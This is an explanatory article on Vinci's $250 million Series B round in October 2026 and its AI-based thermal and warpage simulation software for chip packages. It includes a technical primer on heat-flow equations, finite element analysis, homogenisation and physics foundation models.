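# Vinci's $250 Million Funding Round and AI Physics Simulation for Chip Design

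## The October 2026 funding round and the company

Vinci is a company in Palo Alto, California, whose software predicts how chips and other hardware will heat up and bend before anyone builds them. On 6 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The round was a Series B, in which a start-up with a proven business typically sells shares to pay for rapid expansion into new markets or products. It brought in more than five times the $46 million that Vinci had previously raised since its founding in 2023.

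The private-equity firm Advent, Singapore's state investment company Temasek and the venture-capital firm Xora Innovation jointly led the round. The other participants that Vinci named are AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chip designer AMD, and the venture firms Madrona, Eclipse and Khosla Ventures. This list comes from Vinci's announcement. Simplify's *Vinci4d*, a company profile on a jobs site, reproduces the announcement with light rewording.

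Several of these investors already had ties to Vinci. Xora led its previous round and Eclipse the one before it, Khosla Ventures was already a shareholder, and Temasek backs Xora, as Dina (2026) points out in *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*. Advent therefore appears to be the only lead investor with no earlier tie to the company. The announcement gives no amounts for individual investors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $250 million came from newcomers and how much from firms that already had a stake to protect. Temasek seems to be betting on the field as much as on Vinci. In June 2026 it led a $300 million round for PhysicsX, a British start-up that develops AI models for manufacturing parts such as jet engines and semiconductors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building AI for Manufacturing* (2026).

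AMD's role is less clear. Brian Amick, its senior vice president of technology and engineering, contributed a statement to the announcement about the value of fast simulation early in a design. He did not say that AMD's engineers design with Vinci's software, although Simplify's summary treats his statement as an endorsement of "production use". *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D's physics-driven AI* (Albertson, 2026), written the week after the round, reports an interview in which Hardik Kabaria, Vinci's chief executive, said that the software runs on AMD's processors. If Vinci does well, AMD may therefore gain both as a shareholder and as a seller of the machines on which customers run the product.

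### From a design file to a map of heat and bending

*Vinci*, Chowdhry's interview with Kabaria, records questions that engineers bring to this kind of software, such as whether a device will get hot enough to shut down and whether a package will warp under thermal stress. (A package is the assembly that holds one or more chips and connects them to each other and to the circuit board.) Answering these questions requires a physics simulation, in which a computer solves the equations of heat flow or deformation for that particular design.

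Usually a specialist simplifies the design, divides it into a mesh of small elements, sets up the calculation and waits for a solver, the program that computes an approximate numerical answer. According to Albertson, engineers wait two weeks for results after a design change, compared with about a day when they use Vinci. Kabaria objects mainly to the reliance on specialists. He told Nenni (2026), in *CEO Interview with Dr. Hardik Kabaria of Vinci*, that about one million people worldwide know how to run complex simulation workflows, and that physical decisions across some $4 trillion of hardware development have to wait for them. These are round numbers from someone selling a product, but the bottleneck is easy to recognise, because engineers who have to wait for an expert to run each simulation will request fewer of them, and later in the design process.

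The engineer gives Vinci's software the layout file that the design team already has. For a chip, this is normally in OASIS or GDS, two standard formats that record the shapes on each layer. The software works out the geometry from the file, builds the mesh and runs the calculation. It returns temperatures across the whole object in a heat analysis, or stresses and displacements in a bending analysis. Dinesh Panneerselvam, Vinci's head of technical solutions, said that very little of this needs manual input (quoted in Gayton, 2026, *Physics AI accelerates chip design with Vinci*).

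Vinci's announcement divides the system into four parts: automatic design preparation, "agentic orchestration", a pretrained model that Vinci calls its Foundation Model for Physics, and a set of numerical routines written for graphics processors. "Agentic orchestration" presumably means that AI agents carry out the steps of the workflow in order. Vinci's marketing has been imprecise about what the automation removes. When the company launched in December 2025, it advertised simulation "without meshing", but by February 2026 it was advertising "completely automated meshing". The later phrase is correct, because the software still makes a mesh in place of the engineer.

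Vinci's software runs behind the customer's firewall. Panneerselvam told Gayton's outlet that Vinci trains the model on its own data and never on a customer's, and the company ships the same pretrained model to everyone. Chipmakers all but require this protection, since unreleased layouts are among their most valuable secrets. Because Vinci doesn't adapt the model to each customer, it has to work zero-shot, meaning on a new design with no training or tuning for it.

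Vinci calls the whole arrangement Continuous Physics Reasoning. The idea is that simulation results should be available throughout the design work. Today they arrive at a few separate checkpoints, often after the big choices have been made.

### The founders and the first three years

Kabaria's career explains a good deal of the product. His doctoral work at Stanford was on automatic meshing for complicated real-world shapes, the step that has traditionally taken up much of specialists' time. He then worked at Carbon, a 3D-printing company, where he worked with design and engineering teams at Specialized Bicycle Components and Ford. He told Chowdhry the job had convinced him that conventional simulation software becomes the bottleneck as hardware gets more complex.

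Sarah Osentoski, the co-founder and chief technology officer, led robotics and AI teams at Bosch, the home-robot maker Mayfield Robotics and the robotic-greenhouse company Iron Ox, according to *The ChatGPT for Physics*, seed investor Eclipse's account of why it backed the company. Eclipse also credits her with research in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The early team included people from Carbon, NASA, Nvidia and Tesla.

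Kabaria and Osentoski founded Vinci in 2023 and ran it without publicity for more than two years. The general-purpose design it now sells came later. Kabaria dates it to late 2024, when the two settled a key part of the architecture on a flight back from Singapore. They had been struggling to build something that was not limited to a single use. This is a founder's anecdote and sounds polished, but by his account the core design was less than two years old when investors valued the company at $1.5 billion.

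The Series A closed in September 2025, and on 2 December 2025 Vinci came out of stealth with $46 million in total funding. Xora had led the Series A and Eclipse the seed round, the first outside money a start-up usually takes. A MarketScreener item from the same day, listed by Simplify, puts the amount raised at $36 million. That was probably the Series A alone, with a seed round of about $10 million, although Vinci's release does not split the total. Leaving out the seed round would also explain why Simplify puts Vinci's total funding to date at $286.5 million, rather than the $296 million obtained by adding the new $250 million to the earlier $46 million.

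SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that at launch the product simulated heat, mainly in chips and their packages, though it could also handle larger objects such as electronics enclosures. Vinci said that three semiconductor manufacturers were already using it. Kabaria told Nenni that the company chose semiconductors because they are among the hardest cases: the geometry is dense, the materials are many, and small errors in temperature or stress directly affect whether a part works and how long it lasts. By this reasoning, software that can simulate a modern chip package should be able to handle most other hardware more easily. Starting with chips is reasonable, but success there would not guarantee success elsewhere, since an aircraft wing involves physics that a chip package does not.

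The second product followed on 24 February 2026. It predicts warpage, the bending that occurs when materials that expand by different amounts are heated or cooled together. In a benchmark Vinci published with it, the software took in layout files of about one gigabyte and finished the whole analysis in roughly 30 minutes. The test cases included circuit boards measuring 100 by 100 centimetres with features as small as 20 microns. A uniform grid of 20-micron cells would need 2.5 billion cells to cover a single layer of such a board. In practice engineers use non-uniform meshes, and a good one avoids most of those cells, but this difference in scale is why they normally simplify a board before simulating it.

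By October Vinci was listing a third capability as commercially available, the simulation of heat carried off by a moving fluid such as air from a fan (convective fluid behaviour). Kabaria had named only the first two as the company's strong areas in the April interview with Nenni, so the third probably reached customers over the summer. Vinci also reported a new scale in the announcement, with designs of more than 15 billion degrees of freedom analysed in minutes. Degrees of freedom are the unknown values a simulation has to find, such as the temperature at each point of the mesh. The company had about 70 employees then.

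### What the money is for

Kabaria told Reuters that the money would pay for computing power, new staff and more simulation products, and that the current focus is on growth, as Dina relates. He gave one concrete target, which was to go from two pilot deployments with customers to 20. (How two pilots fit with the three manufacturers of the previous December is a puzzle that belongs with the customer figures.)

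Customers run the software on machines inside their own firewalls, so Vinci should not need a vast data centre to serve them. It presumably uses most of the computing power it buys to produce training data, train the model and test it on each new kind of physics. If so, its computing bill will grow somewhat more with the number of phenomena it tries to cover than with the number of customers it signs.

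Vinci says it will expand in two directions, the first being the number of phenomena it covers. It wants to go from heat, bending and convection to broad coverage of the physics in memory and advanced computing, vehicles, aircraft and satellites. Dina mentions vibration testing and electromagnetics as later additions, and Panneerselvam, speaking at the SEMICON West trade show that same month, added robots and humanoid systems to what customers might simulate. In the Chowdhry interview, Kabaria described hardly any limits: "If it is matter, and you can touch it, Vinci can apply."

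The second direction is to have the software propose designs. Today it predicts how a given design will behave. Vinci wants it to suggest changes, then to handle larger systems with many competing constraints, and eventually to create new designs from a description of what the engineer wants. This is a big step. An engineer can check a prediction about one design against a conventional solver, but proposing a design means searching through a great many, each of which needs its own prediction. The quality of the result also depends on how well someone has specified the goals and constraints. Fast simulation makes such a search practical, so the speed-up that Vinci advertises, up to 1,000 times, matters more to this plan than to the present product.

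Neither direction was new in October 2026. When the company launched, Phil Inagaki of Xora was already predicting "co-design capabilities" across many kinds of hardware. Eclipse went further, describing a platform that already combined simulation, manufacturability checks and "design generation", and was "already extending" into electromagnetics. Ten months later, Vinci's own announcement described creating designs as its most distant goal and electromagnetics as still to come. Like many investors' launch-day posts, Eclipse's had described more than the product could do. In those ten months Vinci shipped bending and convection, both on the physics side of the plan. It has not yet announced a product on the design side, and the October announcement gives no dates for either direction.

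## How engineers compute heat and bending in a chip package

### Why heat limits AI chips

Almost all the electricity that a processor consumes becomes heat, which comes out of a very small area. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) assumes 100 watts per square centimetre for the processor in an AI chip. An electric hotplate at full power produces less than a tenth of that. Power use also varies across the chip. Chen, Di Todaro and colleagues at the Belgian research centre imec simulated packages with maps of power use as fine as 5 microns (*Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power*, 2025). They found that assuming the same power is spread evenly over the chip, a common shortcut, substantially underestimates the peak temperature.

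*A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) explains that hot transistors leak more current, which produces more heat and, in extreme cases, leads to thermal runaway. The chip has to slow down well before that point to prevent damage.

Memory makes the problem harder. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin pieces of silicon called dies. A stack now has up to 16 memory dies, up from four in earlier generations, and a device with four or more stacks gives off over a kilowatt in total, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Deterministic, Solver-Accurate Thermal and Warpage Analysis at Manufacturing Resolution*, which summarises a Vinci white paper. Today the stacks usually sit beside the processor on an interposer, a thin slab that carries the wiring between them. The memory produces less heat than the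 processor but tolerates less of it, and the dies in the middle of a stack are the hardest to cool.

Chip designers would like to put memory directly on top of the processor because shorter connections carry more data. In December 2025, imec presented a study of how this affects temperature. Its researchers modelled a graphics processor (GPU) with four stacks of twelve memory dies each on top of it. The cooling was above the memory, so most of the GPU's heat had to travel up through the stacks. The GPU peaked at 141.7°C, far too hot for the GPU or the memory to work. With the memory beside the GPU and the same cooling, the GPU peaked at 69.1°C, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025).

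The imec team then brought the stacked version down to 70.8°C with changes that included merging memory stacks, cooling the package from both sides and running the GPU more slowly. Halving the GPU's clock frequency alone lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, but it also made AI training steps 28% slower. imec still judges the stacked design better because it fits more computing into each package. All of these temperatures come from a simulation. Companies use computed temperatures like these to choose between architectures years before there is hardware to measure.

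### The equation for steady heat flow

Once a chip has run long enough for its temperatures to settle, they obey the steady heat equation:

div(k grad T) + q = 0

T is the temperature at each point. Its gradient, grad T, is an arrow that points in the direction of the fastest temperature rise, and its length is the rate of that rise in kelvins per metre. The thermal conductivity k measures how easily a material passes heat, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK). It is about 400 for copper, 140 for silicon and 0.5 for the plastic that fills the gaps between solder bumps. The heat source q is the power released per cubic metre, which is zero except where transistors and wires dissipate energy. The divergence, div, is the net flow out of a small volume around a point.

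The equation combines Fourier's law with conservation of energy. By Fourier's law, the heat flux, meaning the power that crosses each square metre, equals −k grad T, with a minus sign because heat flows from hot to cold. By conservation of energy, each small volume passes on exactly as much heat as it receives and generates when its temperature is steady. For a chip that is still warming up, engineers replace the zero on the right with density times heat capacity times the rate at which the temperature rises.

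When heat passes straight through a flat layer, the equation shrinks to something one can do by hand:

temperature drop = heat flux × thickness ÷ conductivity

Engineers often write this as a thermal resistance, by analogy with Ohm's law for electric current. Dinu, Ciuciu and colleagues point out in *Thermal Calibration of Electronic Components using Artificial Intelligence Predictions* that the analogy soon fails. Electrical conductivities span some twenty orders of magnitude between insulators and conductors, but thermal conductivities span only about three. Heat therefore spreads into surrounding material far more than current leaks from a wire, so a realistic calculation has to cover the whole object in three dimensions.

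The model also has to specify what happens at the surface. An engineer can fix the temperature there, fix the heat flux, or let heat leave in proportion to how much hotter the surface is than its surroundings, which is the usual way to represent a heat sink. These boundary conditions can affect the temperature more than the chip itself does. In *A Multiscale Workflow for Thermal Analysis of 3DI Chip Stacks* (Bloomfield, Wasti and colleagues, 2026), a team from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM applied about 0.13 watts per square millimetre to the bottom of a small block of chip. A heat sink on top removed 4 milliwatts per square millimetre for every degree above the surrounding 40°C. By these figures, the top surface has to be about 31 degrees hotter than its surroundings to shed all the heat, while the three-quarters of a millimetre of silicon below it adds only 0.7 degrees. A 10%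 error in the heat sink would therefore change the computed temperature more than leaving out the silicon altogether.

### From the equation to a list of numbers

No one can solve the heat equation exactly for a real package, because the thermal conductivity, k, changes abruptly at every boundary between copper, silicon and plastic. Finite element analysis (FEA), the standard method, approximates the temperature field by computing temperatures at a finite number of chosen points and interpolating between them.

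An engineer first imports the design's geometry, repairs gaps and overlaps, removes details that should not affect the answer, and assigns a material to every part. Choosing which details to remove takes experience. A rounded corner on the lid can probably be removed, but a row of copper-filled holes under the hottest part of the chip may be the main path for heat to leave that area.

Engineers then build a mesh of elements, usually tetrahedra or bricks that meet at shared corner points. A good mesh is fine only where the temperature changes sharply, so Bloomfield and colleagues needed just 12,537 tetrahedra for their block. They put 5,105 of them in a layer of wiring 4.3 microns thick and used larger elements in the plain silicon behind it. A full package has a much wider range of sizes. According to *Transient Multiscale Workflow for Thermal Analysis of 3DHI Chip Stack* (2026), lengths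 span more than nine orders of magnitude, which makes full resolution impractical even on the largest supercomputers.

A heat problem has one degree of freedom for each mesh point, the temperature there. To find these temperatures, the solver needs as many equations as unknowns. It gets them by multiplying the heat equation by a weighting function w and adding up the result over the whole object, which after some calculus gives

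∫ k grad w · grad T dV = ∫ w q dV + terms for the surface.

The standard choice for w is a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at one mesh point and falls to 0 at the points around it. Each function gives one equation, which in effect balances the heat arriving at its point against the heat leaving it. There is one function for each point where the temperature is unknown, so there are as many equations as unknowns.

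In a simple example, three points sit in a row, and 1 watt flows between neighbours for each degree of difference between them. Ten watts enter at the first point, and a heat sink holds the third at 40°C. Heat flowing in equals heat flowing out at each of the first two points, so T₁ − T₂ = 10 at the first and 2T₂ − T₁ = 40 at the second. The solution is T₁ = 60°C and T₂ = 50°C.

A real model produces the same kind of linear system, usually written Ax = b, with millions of rows. The table of coefficients A is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero, because each point exchanges heat directly only with its neighbours. In a mesh of brick-shaped elements, a point shares an element with at most 26 others, so a row of seven million entries has no more than 27 that are nonzero. Storing every entry of a table that size, including the zeros, would take about 400 terabytes, far more than the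 memory of an engineer's workstation.

### Solving the system and checking the answer

Solvers handle such a system in one of two ways. A direct solver eliminates the unknowns one after another, using a highly optimised version of the method taught in school algebra, according to the simulation-software maker COMSOL (2026). It is robust but needs a lot of memory. An iterative solver starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it, which suits very large problems.

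For the three points above, an iterative solver can start by guessing 40°C everywhere. The first equation then falls short by 10 watts, because 10 watts flow in and none flow out. This shortfall, b − Ax, is the residual. The solver adjusts T₁ to satisfy the first equation, then T₂ to satisfy the second, and repeats. T₁ moves from 40 to 50, then 55, then 57.5, and each round halves the residual. After ten rounds the residual is about 0.01 watts, and T₁ is within 0.02 degrees of the right answer.

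This simple scheme is too slow for a large mesh, because a correction travels only from neighbour to neighbour and takes thousands of rounds to cross the package. Practical solvers therefore use the multigrid method, which also solves coarser versions of the same problem, where the far side is only a few points away, and uses the results to correct the fine one. In *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation*, Liu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) used a multigrid solver on one graphics processor to solve a system with 21 million unknowns in about 62 seconds.

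A small residual means that the computer has solved the equations for this particular mesh. If the mesh is too coarse, those equations approximate the physics poorly, even though the residual can still be small. Engineers check for this by refining the mesh and rerunning the calculation until the answer stops changing, a test called mesh convergence. Suppose the peak temperature is 92°C on the first run, 96°C with elements half the size, and 97°C when they are halved again. For simple elements and a smooth temperature field, each halving cuts the error to about a quarter, so the next run should add about 0.25 degrees, and the true value for this model is near 97.3°C.

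The test takes a lot of computation because halving the element size in all three directions multiplies the number of elements by eight. The third run in this example therefore has 64 times as many elements as the first. Engineers under time pressure refine only the regions they worry about, or skip the test and rely on meshes that worked for similar designs.

The number of degrees of freedom is a poor measure of accuracy. It measures the size of the calculation, but a few thousand well-placed elements can give a more accurate result than millions in the wrong places. Adding elements also doesn't correct errors in the conductivities, the power map or the heat sink model.

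### Averaging away the fine structure

Meshing every detail of a package would take too much computation, so engineers replace fine structures with uniform blocks that have averaged properties, a method called homogenisation. For example, they model a layer of thousands of solder bumps surrounded by plastic as a uniform slab with a single thermal conductivity, or a separate one for each direction.

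The value chosen for that conductivity can decide the result. Suppose 1 watt per square millimetre flows through a layer 20 microns thick, which is thinner than a human hair. The formula for a flat layer gives a temperature drop of 20 degrees if the averaged conductivity is 1 W/mK, but only 4 degrees if it is 5 W/mK. That 16-degree difference could determine whether the chip runs at full speed or has to slow down.

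For heat that flows straight through the layer, along the bumps, the usual estimate weights each material by its share of the area. With 25-micron bumps spaced 50 microns apart, solder covers about 20% of the area. At 35 W/mK for solder and 0.55 for the plastic, the average is 7.3 W/mK. Sideways, the heat has to cross plastic between every pair of bumps. For this direction Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Therm-FM*, use a formula for cylinders embedded in another material:

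k = kₘ × [kᵢ + kₘ + f(kᵢ − kₘ)] ÷ [kᵢ + kₘ − f(kᵢ − kₘ)]

Here kᵢ is the conductivity of the cylinders, kₘ is that of the material around them, and f is the cylinders' share of the volume. For the same bumps, the formula gives 0.8 W/mK, a ninth of the value in the other direction. Using one conductivity for the slab in all directions will therefore be badly wrong in at least one of them.

This is Vinci's main complaint about conventional practice. Its white paper, as summarised by Semiconductor Engineering, describes homogenisation as collapsing wiring and bumps into slabs that conduct equally in every direction. That is a fair criticism of the crudest version, but Huang and colleagues calculate a separate conductivity for each direction, as do Bloomfield and colleagues, and such careful averaging can work very well. Huang and colleagues modelled a small stack with and without averaging.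 Resolving every bump and copper-filled hole took 28.5 million elements and 1,766 seconds, while the averaged model took 8,405 elements and 6 seconds. The two temperature fields differed by 0.63%.

This result has two limitations. The stack measured one millimetre by one millimetre and had a regular grid of 100 bumps, which is the easiest kind of structure to average. More importantly, both models took their material properties from the same list, so the comparison tests the averaging but not whether those properties were correct.

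Measurements suggest that it often isn't. IBM engineers built stacks of four test chips joined by solder bumps about 25 microns wide and 16 microns high, heated the bottom chip and read the temperatures from sensors in each layer. The table compares the temperature drops they measured, from Electronics Cooling's *Measured Thermal Resistance of Microbumps in 3D Chip Stacks* (2013), with the area-weighted formula's predictions for the same dimensions. All figures are for 1 watt per square millimetre.

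| Distance between bumps | Conductivity by formula | Drop by formula | Measured drop | Conductivity implied by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microns | 7.3 W/mK | 2.2 K | 8.0 K | 2.0 W/mK |
| 71 microns | 3.9 W/mK | 4.1 K | 15.5 K | 1.0 W/mK |
| 100 microns | 2.2 W/mK | 7.1 K | 19.0 K | 0.8 W/mK |

The real layers add about three to four times as many degrees as the formula predicts. IBM's engineers attribute the excess to resistance where materials meet, to voids in the solder and to the boundaries between its crystal grains. Heat also has to funnel from a broad chip into narrow bumps, which the formula leaves out. A dozen layers of even the best of these bumps would add 96 degrees, which helps explain why imec modeled a different way of joining the memory dies.

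That method is hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads together without solder. Guo, He and colleagues (2026) measured a chip stack joined this way in *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*. They ground and polished samples to expose one layer after another, heated each spot with a laser pulse and used a second pulse to track how quickly it cooled. The bonding layer had a thermal conductivity of more than 9 W/mK, so at about 3 microns thick it would add only a third of a degree at a heat flow of 1 watt per square millimetre. The thin wiring layers had a conductivity of just 1 to 3 W/mK, so 5 microns of wiring would add roughly 2 to 5 degrees at the same heat flow. The copper in the vertical connections reached 72 W/mK, less than a fifth of the handbook value for solid copper.

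Small structures conduct heat poorly because the vibrations and electrons that carry it keep running into surfaces and grain boundaries. Barua and colleagues warn that a model using handbook values therefore overestimates how well heat spreads and underestimates hotspot temperatures. A finer mesh would not correct this, because software that resolves every bump will still compute the wrong temperature if it assigns each one the conductivity of solid solder.

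How much the fine structure matters depends on the case. Bloomfield and colleagues used the layout file to compute a separate set of averaged conductivities for each of 5,105 locations in their wiring layer. The conductivities varied widely, but the temperature across the layer varied by only about a third of a degree when heat entered through four bumps. Their heat load was about an eighth of the 1 watt per square millimetre assumed for a GPU. Because the equation is linear, eight times the heat would produce eight times the variation, or nearly three degrees. That is still modest, but it comes from a single layer less than 5 microns thick.

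### Why packages bend

Silicon expands by 2.6 millionths of its length per degree of warming and copper by 17 millionths, according to the values Liu and colleagues use. Circuit boards expand at about the same rate as copper. A package joins such materials firmly together, so a temperature change bends it or puts it under stress, and usually does both.

The simplest example is a strip of two layers, like the bimetal strip in an old thermostat. Take a strip 50 millimetres long, with 1 millimetre of silicon bonded to 1 millimetre of circuit board, and cool it by 80 degrees. If the layers were separate, the silicon would shrink by about 10 microns and the board by 68. Since neither can slide along the other, the strip curves, with the board on the inside of the curve where the path is shorter. For two layers of equal thickness and stiffness, the textbook formula is

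curvature = 1.5 × difference in expansion rates × temperature change ÷ total thickness

and the middle of the strip rises above its ends by the curvature times the length squared, divided by eight. Here that comes to about 0.27 millimetres, almost four times the height of the ordinary solder bumps (about 70 microns) that connect a chip to the board beneath it. Some of those joints would fail to form or would crack. The square of the length is bad news for AI hardware in particular, because doubling the size of a package quadruples the bow.

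The temperature changes that bend a package mostly happen during manufacture. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) computes warpage from the manufacturing cycle between 25°C and 105°C, and treats the chip's operating temperature of 75°C separately. A package can therefore be too bent to assemble even if it would run cool.

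Real packages are also far from two equal layers. The one Liu and colleagues modelled has 26 layers, with chips covering only part of the area. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *WarPGNN* that formulas for a two-layer strip don't carry over to such structures, so engineers turn to finite elements again. Warpage here means the difference between the highest and lowest vertical displacement across the package.

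The mechanical calculation usually follows the thermal one and takes its temperatures as input. In each element, stress equals stiffness times the part of the deformation that thermal expansion doesn't account for, so a block that is free to expand has no stress, however hot it gets. The software requires the forces on every mesh point to balance, which again gives a large linear system, this time for displacements.

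A mechanical model has three unknowns per mesh point, one for each direction the point can move, while a thermal model has only one, the temperature. Liu and colleagues divided their package into 376 × 408 × 45 bricks, which gave their thermal model 7,092,878 unknowns, one per corner, and their mechanical model 21,278,634. The work more than triples because each of a point's three movements depends on all three movements of its neighbours, which gives the table about nine times as many entries. The large differences in stiffness between solder, silicon and plastic slow the iteration further.

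The mechanical equations have no unique solution for a package that is free to move, because it could drift or turn as a whole without any change in stress. Liu and colleagues therefore pinned one point in all three directions, a second point in two and a third in one. These six constraints prevent drift along and rotation about all three axes but still let the package expand.

Homogenisation affects stress calculations differently from heat calculations. Liu and colleagues accept that averaged blocks give a quick estimate of the overall warpage, but the stress that cracks a joint is concentrated at the edge of a single bump, where copper meets plastic, and averaging smooths it out. This is a convincing argument for resolving the bumps, but it is unclear whether their own mesh does so. The package is 60 millimetres wide, so the bricks are about 150 microns across on average, six times the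 width of the bumps in IBM's test chips. The mesh is uneven and may be much finer around the bumps, but they report results for only one mesh and no convergence test. Such a test would be hard to pass for stress anyway, because at a perfectly sharp corner between two materials the computed stress can keep rising as the elements shrink.

### Where the time goes

Geometry clean-up and meshing usually take the largest share of an analyst's effort, especially in structural problems. Much of the rest is rework, when a mesh fails or a result looks implausible and the analyst has to return to an earlier step. Choosing the boundary conditions and deciding what to average take less time but more judgement. The computer solves the linear system, then solves it again on ever larger meshes for the convergence test.

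Engineers reportedly wait two weeks after a design change, and computing is often the smaller part of that wait. The detailed model by Huang and colleagues took half an hour to run, and COMSOL describes large jobs that run overnight. Preparation, rework and the queue for a specialist probably take up most of the two weeks. If so, a faster solver alone would not shorten the wait much.

Once a geometry is set up, engineers can repeat a simulation on it without preparing each run by hand. Dinu and colleagues wrote a script that ran more than 50,000 simulations of a six-layer package in the commercial program Ansys, changing the conductivities each time. But a new shape takes people time to set up, and chip designers produce new shapes constantly.

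Vinci automates the geometry and the mesh for this reason. Software that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote also reads standard chip layout files, builds thousands of small three-dimensional models from them and meshes each one automatically. The one step still done by hand was copying the thickness and material properties of every layer from the manufacturer's spreadsheet.

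## What a foundation model for physics is

Bloomfield and colleagues automated the geometry and the mesh with ordinary code, so this part of Vinci's product doesn't need AI. Vinci's larger claim is that, for the calculation itself, it has trained a model of physical behaviour, called the Foundation Model for Physics, that works on designs outside its training data. The term "foundation model" comes from language AI, where it means a model that a developer trains once on very broad data and other people then use for many tasks.

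A foundation model for physics is a single pretrained model that predicts how new designs will behave without retraining. Let p be the shapes, the conductivity at every point, the heat sources and the boundary conditions that together define one heat problem. Each p has one temperature field T as its solution, written T = G(p), where G is called the solution operator. A solver computes G(p) from scratch for each problem. A learned model is a formula F(p, θ), where θ stands for millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights on many example problems until F comes close to G, and after that a prediction takes one pass through the formula. A foundation model's weights must also work, unchanged, on problems that differ considerably from the examples.

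People disagree about how much the problems should differ. NVIDIA uses the term for models that generalise across geometries and operating conditions, which could all involve the same kind of physics. Anima Anandkumar, who helped to develop the Fourier neural operator, has the broader goal of building one model that spans many phenomena and does both simulation and design, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. She has not built it yet. Vinci's model, which covers heat, bending and convection, would count under NVIDIA's usage if it works as described, but not under Anandkumar's.

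Developers of physics foundation models disagree about whether to retrain them for each new problem. Researchers at Berkeley Lab pretrained a model on a mixture of equations, then adapted it to each problem with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* likewise presents the research group Polymathic AI's models as a strong starting point for scientists' own projects. Vinci rules out fine-tuning because it ships the same weights to every customer.

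### Solvers, surrogates and language models

A conventional solver needs no training examples. It works on any shape that an engineer can mesh, and the engineer can make the answer more accurate by refining the mesh and running more iterations. But solving a thousand similar designs takes about a thousand times as much computation as solving one.

A surrogate model is also a learned formula, but its developer trains it for one kind of design and can then reuse it on similar designs. With Siemens's Simcenter PhysicsAI, for example, a manufacturer trains a model on its own past simulations and then gets quick predictions for similar parts. A carmaker that has simulated several hundred brackets could use such a model on the next bracket, but the same model would probably do poorly on a gearbox. Kabaria told Nenni that surrogates suit narrow problems and need retraining as conditions change,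 which is awkward in the chip industry because companies guard their design data closely.

The difficulty of building a surrogate depends on what changes between cases. In a fixed package with fixed cooling, the temperature rise is proportional to the power. If the chip has 100 blocks whose power can vary, an engineer can simulate each block alone, store the results, then scale and add them to reproduce the solver's answer for any mix of block powers, without machine learning. This shortcut fails when the geometry or the materials change, because temperature is not proportional to conductivity. A new chip layout changes both at thousands of places, so Vinci's claim to handle new designs zero-shot is much stronger than a claim to make fast predictions for a known design.

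Many learned models of this kind are neural operators, neural networks that approximate the solution operator G. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2026) names two prominent designs, the Fourier neural operator and DeepONet. The Fourier neural operator does much of its computation on the waves that make up a field, and the global weather model FourCastNet 3 uses a version for the sphere. DeepONet builds the solution from a set of learned functions.

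Developers can train such models in two ways. One is to run a solver on many examples and penalise the difference between F and the solver's result. The other is to put F into the equation itself and penalise whatever fails to cancel, which for heat is the average of

(div(k grad F) + q)²

over many points. That needs no solver runs. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) work this way, usually for one problem at a time. Wiesner and colleagues regard both PINNs and neural operators as specialised tools that struggle with new equations or boundary conditions unless someone retrains them.

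Mathematically, a surrogate and a foundation model are both a formula F with fixed weights. They differ only in the range of problems over which F stays close to G. A developer can widen that range by training F on more varied examples, but can measure it only by testing F on new designs.

A language model that operates simulation software is a different kind of system. It can write the input file, start the run and summarise the output, but a solver still calculates the temperatures. It would typically go wrong in the set-up. If it enters the wrong cooling for the heat sink, the solver will accurately solve the wrong problem. In the podcast write-up *The Physics Problem Nobody Solved for 60 Years*, Kabaria says Vinci's physics model is "not built on anything that is a language model". He points out that a language model outputs the next piece of text, whereas a physics model has to output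 fields of temperature, displacement, velocity or pressure. Vinci's "agentic orchestration" may well use a language model alongside the physics model, since most AI agents do.

### Vinci's five criteria

Vinci published its own definition in 2026 in *Foundation Model For Physics*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering. The article describes a system that can reason about physical behaviour in many scenarios without being rebuilt, retrained or tuned for each one. It also lists five capabilities that a true foundation model must have, though an ordinary finite element program already has most of them.

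| Criterion | What Vinci requires | Does an ordinary FEA program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation across systems | It applies to new designs, geometries and operating conditions without rebuilding | Yes, though someone has to set up each case |
| Deterministic execution | The same inputs give the same outputs | Yes, apart from rounding in the last digits on parallel machines |
| Solver-grounded validation | Developers benchmark its outputs against trusted FEA solvers and engineering baselines | Yes, it is such a solver |
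| Continuous Physics Reasoning | Results are available throughout design work | Only for designs that are quick to set up and solve |
| Workflow automation | Engineers do less set-up, meshing and case-by-case work | Partly, with scripts |

Generalisation is the hardest of these for a learned model, though solvers have always had it. Engineers gave it up for speed when they moved from solvers to surrogates, and Vinci promises to restore it.

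Determinism is easier to achieve than it sounds, and it is not evidence of accuracy. Chatbots give different answers to the same question mainly because they choose each word partly at random. A neural network that outputs a temperature field doesn't need this step, so with fixed weights it will return the same field for the same input, apart from rounding differences. That field can still be wrong by the same five degrees each time. Engineers do need repeatable results to tell whether a change in temperature came from the design or from the software.

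The validation criterion should supply that evidence, but it requires only that someone benchmark the outputs. It does not specify a maximum error, how many designs to test, or how different they should be.

Continuous Physics Reasoning is the least settled of the five. The sponsored article makes it a criterion for being a foundation model but also calls it "the workflow they enable", so the definition is partly circular. By October it had become a name for the technology. Gayton uses it for the combination of Vinci's foundation model with a "GPU-native physics kernel", and Bipsiq's *Vinci Raises $250 Million in Series B at $1.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) refers to "Continuous Physics Reasoning technology". The original idea, that results are available throughout the design work, concerns waiting times, and any sufficiently fast and automatic method could satisfy it.

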